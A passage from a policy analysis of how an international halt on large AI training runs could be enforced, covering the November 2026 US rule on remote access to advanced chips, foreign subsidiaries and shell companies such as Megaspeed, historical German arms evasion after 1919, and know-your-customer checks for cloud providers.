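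Tan also reports reasons to keep allowing these rentals. They may let American agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, and the United States can carry out a threat to cut off access only once. China might also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths. Most of these arguments concern rivalry between the two countries and would be much weaker in a halt that both had joined. The argument about intelligence would still partly apply, because a government may learn more from a suspicious customer on a domestic cloud than from one it has driven abroad.

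### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The department filed the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later.

The rule restricts remote access indirectly, although news reports often describe it as treating remote access as an export. A company needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they will go to a data centre giving "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group is a list of countries under American arms embargoes and includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS will judge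 applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format it uses. For one H100:

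989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This agrees with TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s, reported in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several networked to operate as one. If a data centre imports chips for local customers and later gives a Chinese company access to more than the threshold, whoever holds the chips needs a licence at that point.

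Data centres that were already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This threat matters less to a provider that already has all the chips it needs than to one that wants to buy more.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

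Because the rule operates through exports, it appears to leave chips inside the United States largely unaffected. Closing that second gap would still require an act of Congress.

### Doubts about enforcement

The rule depends on what exporters and data centres know about their customers. Before the rule was published, Tan warned that shell companies can hide who owns a customer and that a customer can spread its work over several data centres. Government auditors had already found BIS overstretched by its work on hardware exports, so providers would have to do most of the checking, and they lose revenue when they turn a customer away.

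The rule's legal basis may also face a challenge. Stanciuc noted in August that BIS had built its powers around physical goods, which left it unclear whether the agency could police cloud contracts. Requiring a licence for the chips rather than the contract avoids some of that problem. But Morrison Foerster calls several of the rule's statements about past rentals "contestable", so companies may argue in court over deals they made when the 2009 opinion was the best guide to the law.

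Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing those five countries and that Commerce has not yet explained how it will measure success. Political commitment is also uncertain. Inquisitr, citing Axios, reports that Commerce delayed acting for a year, even though President Trump had approved restrictions three times, because the Commerce Secretary feared worse trade relations with China.

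Suppliers and lenders still reacted within weeks. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled. These are early figures from one firm, and delayed orders may resume once licences arrive. But the reaction suggests that a government can change how large suppliers behave well before its first prosecution.

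Controls on the chips themselves have let many through. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026, also for SemiAnalysis) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including the rest of the server and the cooling, that is equivalent to roughly a million H100s.

### How far the comparison holds

Export controls keep foreigners away from American chips, but a halt would also have to stop a country's own companies. The remote-access part of the November rule doesn't prevent an American developer from renting 10,000 chips in Malaysia and training any model it wants. The exemption for American companies in the five named countries would be a serious loophole in a halt, because some of the developers best able to carry out a forbidden training run are American.

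A government also has much more power over its own companies than over foreign ones. BIS cannot search Moonshot's offices in Beijing. If a company in San Francisco rented chips abroad, the FBI could still get a warrant for its office, and prosecutors could demand bank records, question staff and charge executives. The Chinese cases probably make offshore rental look easier in this respect than it would be for a company whose own government was trying to stop it, because Alibaba and ByteDance had no reason to hide their rentals from Chinese police.

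The American threshold is far too high for a halt like MIRI's. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would reach the halt's training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, and a customer could rent that many without triggering the licence requirement. Matching MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would require lowering the threshold to about 250,000 TPP, one forty-seventh of the present figure. Officials and providers would then have many more customers to check, because sixteen H100s rent for about $29,000 a month at 2025 prices, which many ordinary businesses could pay.

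The November rule depends mainly on who the customer is and how much computing power it rents. A halt that allowed inference would depend instead on what the customer was computing, which is far harder for a provider to establish than the customer's nationality.

Host countries would also have different motives under a halt. Through its controls, the United States asks Malaysia to give up revenue for the sake of a rivalry between two other countries, and Tan expects such demands to meet diplomatic objections. A country that had joined a halt would have accepted the same duty as every other member. A non-party, though, could attract customers because other countries had turned them away, and those customers might pay more if the halt was more effective elsewhere.

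### How much capacity would remain outside

Nobody has published a complete count of AI chips by country. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found in early 2025 that about 75% of the capacity in the AI supercomputers it could identify was in the United States and 15% was in China. Its data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total and are now more than a year and a half old. Even so, American and Chinese participation would probably matter far more than any other country's.

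The remaining tenth included Japan and Europe, where many countries might join. Suppose non-parties ended up with only 1% of the world's chips. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents, a round number for illustration that is probably too low, non-parties would have 100,000. The table compares this with the real cases, assuming 40% utilisation and 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each Blackwell chip.

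| Chips on one job | Time for 10^24 FLOP (MIRI ceiling) | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest runs of 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s (American licence threshold) | 39 days | 53 years |
| 2,300 Blackwells (INF Tech) | 6 days | 8 years |
| 15,000 B200s (Tencent) | 21 hours | 14 months |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 7 hours | 5 months |

Tan argues against cloud controls on the grounds that INF Tech's chips were enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That is reassuring if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but not if it is to enforce a halt, because the same 2,300 chips could break the MIRI ceiling in less than a week. A thousand H100s draw about 1.4 megawatts, which would hardly stand out among the data centres of southern Malaysia.

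Training runs as large as the biggest of 2025 would be much harder to move offshore. A company would need most of the 100,000 chips in the example for months, and other customers would already be using many of them. Long contracts limit what a newcomer can rent, but a company that had signed one before the halt could use it to keep training. A halt law would therefore have to address existing contracts as well as new ones.

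If China stayed out of the halt, companies could find much more computing capacity abroad. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP, an American think tank, which estimates that these chips would provide about as much compute as one laboratory the size of OpenAI has. These were orders, not deliveries, and Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock at the time. Even so, together with the chips that SemiAnalysis traced and those that China makes itself, they indicate capacity for many large runs, though an American company might not want to train its most valuable model in a rival's data centre.

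If both the United States and China joined, participants could do much more. American and Chinese companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, so a non-party would struggle to replace a supplier that cut it off. Tan's warning that strict American rules may push countries towards Chinese chips would no longer apply. Officials could refuse to approve chip transfers to any country that hosted forbidden runs. Participants could also bar companies in non-parties from their clouds, but this would mainly affect smaller experiments and inference, since those clouds could not lawfully host a run above the ceiling for anyone.

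A non-party that is refused new chips still has its old ones, which may work for five years or more. It might, for example, lose a fifth of its chips each year and get no replacements. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the remaining chips could do about 2.4 times as much each year as the year before. After three years, they could do nearly fourteen times as much as the original stock could at the start. A halt that also restricted research would presumably slow this growth. Without such a slowdown, participants would have to persuade non-parties to join, or buy their chips, within the first few years.

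## Could a foreign subsidiary or shell company carry on the work?

A developer that rents computers abroad usually signs the contract itself, so its own government can prosecute it. It could instead set up a subsidiary, a company that it owns or controls, in a country outside the halt to do the training. The subsidiary would have its own directors, bank account and contracts, and would legally be a foreign company. Whether a ban at home covers it depends on how the legislature words the ban and how far other countries accept laws that apply to companies abroad.

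### When a state can regulate conduct abroad

Territory is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate whatever happens inside its borders, including the domestic part of a scheme completed abroad. If executives in San Francisco approve a training run in a non-party state, wire the money and send the code, the United States may regulate those acts because they took place in California.

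A state may also make rules for its nationals wherever they are. A company's nationality usually follows its place of incorporation. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, Belgians owned most of a company that was incorporated in Canada and operated in Spain. The International Court of Justice held that Belgium could not bring a claim over the shareholders' losses, because the company was Canadian. By the same reasoning, a subsidiary that a Californian developer incorporates in Malaysia is Malaysian, even if the developer owns every share.

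The United States sometimes regulates foreign companies because Americans own or control them, though other governments often dispute this. American export controls also still apply to American chips after resale, whatever the new owner's nationality, and they cover some foreign chips made with American technology.

The US Supreme Court has long presumed that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and it reaffirmed this in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). A halt law that only forbade "any person" to train a large model would therefore probably not cover training runs abroad.

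Company law protects the parent too. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant in Michigan, the Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable for its subsidiary's acts merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary. It is liable if the subsidiary is a sham, or if the parent itself ran the polluting operations. Under a halt, the same rule would make a parent liable if its engineers managed the forbidden run, but perhaps not if it only supplied capital and waited for the results. A legislature that wants to hold a passive parent liable has to write that into the law.

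### Four existing rules

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member state to forbid people and companies ("natural and legal persons") from doing chemical weapons work on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction. Each state must also extend its criminal law to such work done anywhere in the world, but only by "natural persons" of its nationality. An American chemist who makes nerve gas for a foreign subsidiary commits a crime under American law. The treaty does not require the United States to punish the subsidiary, and if the subsidiary employs only foreigners, the clause covers none of its employees.

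American sanctions on Iran also cover the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. Until 2012, these subsidiaries could trade with Iran as long as no American took part. Halliburton, the Texan oil-services company, worked there until 2007 through a subsidiary registered in the Cayman Islands. Congress closed this gap in the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012. The Treasury's regulation now forbids a foreign entity from knowingly dealing with Iran if an American person or company holds at least 50% of it by vote or value, holds a majority of its board seats, or "otherwise controls" its actions, policies or personnel decisions. The American parent is liable for the civil penalty. The Treasury allowed subsidiaries to trade with Iran again in January 2016 under the nuclear deal, and restored the ban in 2018.

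The Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since January 2025, is the one of the four that relates most closely to AI. It forbids Americans to make certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. An American parent must also take "all reasonable steps" to stop any foreign entity it controls from making an investment the parent could not make itself. Control generally means holding more than 50% of the votes. In judging the parent's steps, the Treasury considers whether it used its shareholder rights, trained staff and audited the subsidiary. Congress put the programme into statute in December 2025 and allowed 450 days for new regulations, so a revised version is due by March 2027.

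The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule addresses subsidiaries by restricting who sellers can supply without a licence. Foreign companies on the department's Entity List need a licence to receive American goods. Historically, Fenwick notes, restrictions on a listed company did not extend to the companies it owned, so those subsidiaries could go on buying. The September 2025 rule extended the restrictions to any company owned "at least 50 percent", directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies, according to JD Supra's *One-Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities*. If a company has several listed owners, the strictest of their restrictions applies, the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. A seller that knows a company has a listed owner but cannot find out how much that owner holds must apply for a licence, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates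 Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*.

That rule operated for about six weeks before the government suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). A state might also give up part of a halt in a trade negotiation.

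| Rule | Which foreign companies it covers | Who answers for a breach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | None abroad, only staff who are nationals | The individual | In force since 1997 |
| Iran sanctions | Those that Americans own (50% or more) or control | The American parent | Restored in 2018 |
| Outbound investment rule | Those in which an American parent has over 50% of the votes | A parent that did not take reasonable steps | In force; revision due by March 2027 |
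| Affiliates Rule | Those that listed companies own (50% or more) | Mainly the seller | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |

Suppose an American developer owns 60% of a company in a non-party state, and that company completes a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A halt law modelled on Article VII would let prosecutors charge any American who worked on the run. One modelled on the Iran sanctions would also let the Treasury fine the developer. Under the outbound model, the developer could defend itself by showing it had tried to prevent the run. If the developer cut its stake to 40%, the outbound model would normally stop applying, and the Iran model would apply only if officials proved control in some other way. The affiliates model would cut off the subsidiary's supply of chips rather than punish the run, and only after the government had listed the parent.

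For a halt, the Iran model looks like the best starting point, combined with criminal liability for individuals as in Article VII.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to find out who owns a company and where its chips are. It began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. According to Thairath Online, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's chief executive. In November 2023 the British Virgin Islands company sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, now its sole director. When The Straits Times visited Tan's registered home, a relative said Tan did not live there and was believed to be based in China. Megaspeed's office showed no sign of activity.

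None of this is illegal in itself. Citing Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, Thairath Online also reports that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. Even if the chips were only as fast as H100s, running them at 40% utilisation for about three and a half months could match the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025.

Governments have established much less than the press has alleged. The fullest official account is *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. Singapore's police and customs began investigating in February 2025, on suspicion that companies had made false declarations when buying servers. They found that the servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and tried to learn whether they had then gone elsewhere. In February 2026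 the police concluded that there was insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

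The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List in November 2026, and it will review any licence application with a presumption of denial. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but its notice contains no finding that diversion took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

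Criminal charges followed on December 8, when prosecutors accused an executive, Shuwei Shao, of conspiring with others, including two people charged in March, to divert servers containing Nvidia technology to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The indictment alleges that Shao acted on Megaspeed's behalf (Associated Press, in Scripps News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations, and Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants. Inquisitr repeats a larger claim from Politico, that Megaspeed has been accused of using subsidiaries to funnel hundreds of thousands of processors into China.

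Megaspeed says it conducts a "legitimate and lawful business" and that Huang left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). It has hired an American law firm to do a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

The investigation has been slow because the evidence is in several countries. Singapore's police could not rely on declarations made in Singapore and needed records from the countries the servers came from and went to. They asked for information about Supermicro, the American company that supplied servers, and in July 2025 they asked American officials to secure its cooperation. They repeated the request several times, and the ministry says they have still received little. Although the two governments are friendly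 and have capable police forces, Singapore did not learn of American interest in Megaspeed until the day of the American inspection in June 2025, about four months after its own investigation began.

### AI services for Chinese-owned subsidiaries

Companies also use subsidiaries openly when the law restricts only the parent. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies with suspected links to the Chinese military. That list restricts what the Defense Department may buy but does not forbid American companies to sell AI services to the subsidiaries, so the sales were lawful.

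Instead, each AI company sets its own rules. Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong but bans distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's output. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its terms, and it suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic restricts access in China and Hong Kong. If a halt left such decisions to each provider, companies could get around it by using the most lenient one.

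The Atlantic Council compares this with the spyware trade, in which vendors set up subsidiaries abroad to escape export controls. The Israeli firm QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. Founders and staff often reappear at new companies when the old ones attract attention, so the Council recommends tracking key people as well as company names.

As with the offshore rentals, these parent companies are beyond the reach of American police, but the parent of a company evading a halt would be in a participating country.

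### German arms firms after 1919

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to build or acquire submarines and tightly restricted its production of other arms. Several German companies continued the work in countries that the treaty did not bind.

In 1922 three shipyards, including one owned by the steel and arms maker Krupp, founded a submarine design office in the Netherlands called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, or IvS. It was a Dutch company staffed by German engineers. It sold designs to foreign navies, and yards in the Netherlands, Finland and Spain built the boats. This work let the engineers keep their skills and test new designs at sea. One boat built in Finland was the prototype for the small submarines with which Germany began its new fleet. The German navy commissioned the first of these on June 29, 1935, eleven days after Britain agreed that Germany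 could have submarines again.

Krupp also supplied patents and designs to Bofors, a Swedish arms maker, in exchange for shares. By the mid-1920s it held about a third of the company, partly through a Swedish holding company, and its engineers worked on guns there. Sweden later tightened its rules on foreign ownership of arms firms, and Krupp gave up its shares by 1935. The aircraft maker Junkers agreed in 1922 to build planes at Fili, near Moscow. But the Soviet government ordered fewer aircraft than Junkers had expected, and the company ran out of money and quarreled with the German army over who should pay. Its complaints to members of parliament helped expose the army's secret work in Russia in 1926.

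The armed forces were behind much of this. Krupp reached a secret understanding with the defence ministry in January 1922. The navy subsidised IvS and dealt with it through a front company in Berlin, while the army promised Junkers money for the Russian factory. Military officers hid some of these arrangements from parliament and cabinet ministers, so the civilian government did not always instigate them, but they were still closer to state defection than to corporate evasion. The companies had public money and official protection, and German police were not looking for them. A company evading a halt would have no such protection and would have to pay for the work itself. The failure at Fili suggests that funding could be a serious obstacle even with a government's help.

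IvS shows how little a company may need to move. It owned no shipyard and needed only engineers, drawings and foreign customers. An AI subsidiary could likewise rent its chips and bring in the staff, code and model. IvS also preserved submarine expertise for 13 years so that it could be used when the ban ended, and a company that expected an AI halt to be temporary might have the same aim.

### Making the parent liable

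A forbidden run could be worth far more than the subsidiary that carries it out. In the earlier illustration, a secret model is worth $10 billion. If the subsidiary has assets of $50 million and only the subsidiary can be fined, evasion pays unless the chance of detection is above 99.5%. If the parent must pay $20 billion, the threshold falls to 33%. A halt law therefore needs to make the parent liable, as the Iran sanctions do.

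Parent companies do not always know what their subsidiaries are doing. Stanley Black & Decker, an American toolmaker, bought control of a Chinese company in 2013 after the company agreed to stop selling to Iran. The subsidiary then sent or tried to send 23 shipments of tools there, worth about $3.2 million, and used trading companies and false documents to hide them. The US Treasury found that the parent had no procedures for checking that the sales had stopped, and in 2019 the parent paid about $1.9 million to settle. If a parent can be held liable without proof that it knew, it has good reason to audit its subsidiaries. A defence of reasonable steps, as in the outbound rule, is fairer to a parent that was deceived, but it also rewards one that collects compliance paperwork and asks no further questions. One compromise would be to fine the parent in every case and reserve prison for people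 who knew.

The law should require a parent company to shut down a subsidiary's AI project before selling the subsidiary. When Congress extended the Iran sanctions to foreign subsidiaries in 2012, it gave parents a few months to avoid penalties by selling their stakes. That works for a business that sells tools, but the buyer of an AI subsidiary would get the chips, the staff and a half-trained model.

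### Getting under an ownership threshold

A fixed ownership threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Commerce based its Affiliates Rule on the 50% test in the Treasury's sanctions, which can cover a company even when a listed company's economic share of it is below 50%. If a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the listed company's economic share of B is only 25%. B is still covered, because A counts as a restricted company and owns half of it. The test also adds together the shares of listed owners, so two of them can't avoid it by taking 25% each.

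A 49% stake is not covered, however, if the other 51% belongs to someone who is not listed, even a friend or an employee. Krupp's holding of about a third in Bofors would not have counted. A 25% threshold would have covered it, but would also cover many ordinary investors who have no say in what a company does. A developer may also need no shares at all, since it could lend the money, supply the model and sign a contract giving it the results.

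Shell companies make even a well-chosen ownership threshold hard to apply, because officials must know who the owners are. A field experiment found that many agents would form such companies without proper identity checks. The BIS remote-access rule of November 2026 uses a broader test than an ownership percentage. It requires data centres and chip exporters to look for direct or indirect "ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries.

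A functional test would work better for a halt. A company would be responsible for a training run if it directed the run, paid for it, supplied the model or had a right to the result, regardless of its stake in the entity that carried out the run. This test is vaguer than an ownership threshold, so honest companies would need official guidance and perhaps a way to get advance rulings on joint ventures. An ownership threshold could still help by creating a presumption of control. A parent that owned more than, say, 25% of a subsidiary would have to show that it did not control it.

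### Keeping staff and model weights at home

An inexperienced foreign subsidiary would need help from its parent, and much of that help would come from the parent's home country. US sanctions on Iran already forbid Americans to approve, finance or otherwise facilitate a foreigner's transaction if an American could not legally carry it out. A halt law with a similar clause would make it a crime to send money, code or a model to a forbidden project abroad. Prosecutors could then charge people for what they did at home, which would avoid most arguments about jurisdiction.

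Governments can also restrict what their citizens do abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China without a licence. Within days ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The US rule worked quickly because individuals faced penalties for breaking it. A similar rule would not affect a researcher from a non-party state who goes home and takes a job there. Participating states could hardly forbid foreign researchers to leave, and human rights law also protects citizens' right to leave. But these states could make it a crime for their own nationals to do the forbidden work abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to do for chemical weapons.

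A model's parameters, or weights, are easier to move than people. A subsidiary that received them could skip the original training and start improving the model. A thousand H100s would reach the MIRI draft's post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in about three days. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The government never enforced it, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. Its threshold was also a hundred times the MIRI training ceiling, so a halt would need a lower one. A halt would also need security inside the company, because a transfer that takes an hour or two will usually be over before any licensing officer learns of it. Neither measure would control weights that a developer has already published.

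### Objections from host states

In June 1982 the United States extended its ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. European governments, which wanted the gas, objected. That September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver its equipment despite the ban, because American ownership did not make it an American company. The United States lifted the ban in November. The European Union later put the same objection into law. Its 1996 blocking statute forbids companies incorporated in the EU, including American-owned subsidiaries, to comply with the American laws on its list, and in 2018 the EU added the restored Iran sanctions. A subsidiary can therefore face penalties in one country for doing what another requires.

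A non-party could pass a similar law against a halt, forbidding local subsidiaries to stop a training run on a foreign government's orders or to hand over their records. The parent would then have to choose between breaking the law at home and giving up the subsidiary. Home states would do better to penalize the parent and its staff, which they can do without the host's consent, and to offer the host benefits for cooperating. The Scher draft lists security and access to AI infrastructure as possible benefits of joining, with sanctions as a fallback.

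If a country outside the halt has a fraud law, a company that lies to obtain chips can be prosecuted there even if the training is legal. Singapore, for example, does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but its Ministry of Home Affairs says it will act against companies that break Singapore's own laws to get around them. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud in buying servers, with sentences of up to 20 years. A subsidiary that tells its suppliers the truth would be safe from that charge, and it might have no reason to lie in a country that hasn't joined the halt.

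## Would identity checks by cloud providers stop it?

A company that trains a model on rented chips, whether in its own name or through a subsidiary, has to deal with whoever owns them. Governments could require the owner to check its customers, as banks already must under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how such rules might apply to the cloud.

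### How banks check their customers

When a small trading company applies for an account at an American bank, the bank has to confirm that the company exists, identify the beneficial owners, who ultimately own or control it, and verify who they are. The bank also rates each customer's risk and asks riskier customers for more information, such as where their money comes from. After opening the account, it keeps checking whether the payments fit the business the customer described. If a supposed furniture importer starts receiving large sums from strangers and sending them abroad the same day, the bank should file a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and it doesn't have to prove a crime to do so.

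Most countries have similar rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, writes the international standards. It also names countries that fall short of them, and banks in member countries are then supposed to treat customers from those countries with more suspicion.

These duties had little effect until the government enforced them. Egan and Heim report that American regulators let banks ignore the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and most banks did. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, reports rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid them.

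### Applying the checks to compute

Egan and Heim would require identity checks by any provider with enough AI chips to let a customer exceed a compute threshold. They suggested setting the threshold near the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so that the scheme would affect only a handful of customers.

Before a customer passed the threshold, the provider would collect its incorporation papers, its directors' names and its beneficial owners' identity details, and check them against government registers. The customer would also explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for. The provider would then watch for signs that the use had changed, and report customers that matched the government's high-risk profile, such as companies on sanctions lists or with unexplained funding, or anyone asking for far more compute than the best existing models had needed. A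 customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access, and the government could order a provider to suspend a customer that broke the rules.

The provider could do the counting without seeing any code or data, because it already bills by the chip-hour. For the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, on H100s at 40% utilisation:

10^24 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 700,000 chip-hours

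A provider that did not know the utilisation could assume that the chips ran at full speed and flag the customer at 280,000 chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest earlier warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. However, the count covers everything the customer runs, and they note that developers may use two to four times as much compute on a project as on the training run alone. A customer can therefore pass the threshold without having done a forbidden run, so a provider can use the count to decide whom to question, but not as proof of a violation.

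Egan and Heim expected the scheme to be cheap because they thought customers would fall into two groups, a few very large ones and a great many far below the threshold. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars also usually go through a sales team, which already wants to know who is paying. Both points are much weaker at the limits in the MIRI draft:

| Size of run | Chip-hours | Rental cost at $2.50 an hour |
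|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (MIRI approval limit) | 7,000 | $18,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP (MIRI post-training ceiling) | 70,000 | $180,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI training ceiling) | 700,000 | $1.8 million |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP (common estimate for GPT-4) | 14 million | $35 million |

An $18,000 order is routine, so a scheme that caught every run needing approval under the draft would have to examine thousands of ordinary businesses and university laboratories.

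Identity checks would not be enough, because a halt forbids an activity regardless of who does it. A well-known developer could rent chips in its own name, provide genuine documents and lie only about the purpose. The checks would not reveal that lie, but they would still help investigators by identifying who rented the chips.

### Four jobs for a provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give cloud providers a wider role in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They describe four jobs and consider some much more feasible than others.

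Cloud providers would act as securers, protecting customers' models from theft. Heim and colleagues think existing security is probably good enough against opportunists but not against skilled and persistent attackers. This matters under a halt because someone who stole a model could skip most of the forbidden training.

Cloud providers would record who used which chips and for how long. They already do much of this for billing, so Heim and colleagues rate it "highly feasible". If a suspicious model appeared, investigators could use the records to reconstruct the training run.

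As verifiers, providers would confirm a customer's identity and compare its use of the chips with what it had declared. Heim and colleagues think providers can measure the compute and probably tell large training jobs from inference, though a customer may try to disguise its jobs. Providers cannot check which data or code a customer used without looking at the data or code itself.

The last job, enforcement, is the most valuable for a halt. A provider can close an account within minutes, during the run, whereas a fine comes after the model exists. The provider can also refuse to start the run. Heim and colleagues suggest that it might withhold compute until the customer proves it has notified the government of a large run. Under the MIRI draft, the customer could instead have to show the inspectors' written approval. This would add almost no paperwork for an honest customer. A dishonest one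 would have to forge a document that the provider could check with a single call.

Heim and colleagues would separate the decision to cut off access from the checking. A government may have intelligence that the provider lacks, and some breaches deserve a milder response, such as slowing a job while officials investigate.

### The unfinished American rule

The United States has tried since 2021 to put part of this into law. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identities of foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the duty to foreign resellers and required reports on foreigners who train large AI models, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explains.

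In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders. Providers and their foreign resellers would have to run written identification programmes and report foreign customers who trained large models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The department could also bar particular foreigners or countries from American cloud services, according to the National Law Review. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* adds that the checks would extend to anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or exercised substantial control over it.

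The comment period closed in April 2024, and the rule seems to have stalled. In January 2025 Trump revoked Order 14110, the original basis for the reports on AI training, but left in place his own earlier order on identity checks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 guide from a company that sells identity checks, also treats the rule as not yet final and says that providers would have a year to comply once it is.

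Even if Commerce finished the rule, it would do little to enforce a halt, because it covers only foreign customers. A Californian developer renting compute from a Californian provider would face no check. Heim and colleagues recommend extending the checks to domestic customers who use compute on the scale needed for the most advanced models.

Export law gives providers another reason to ask about their customers. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, a data-centre operator needs to know where a large customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators to review how they vet customers. It also advises operators with several sites to consider keeping compute for Chinese-owned customers separate. The rule applies when a company has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and American export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

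India has had a broader rule since 2022. Its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, requires data centres and cloud providers to record each customer's validated name and address, ownership, and purpose in hiring the service, and to keep the records for at least five years. The rule has no compute threshold, and CERT-In did not write it with AI training in mind. It also covers virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and several VPN companies moved their servers out of India rather than comply.

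### The shell-company experiment

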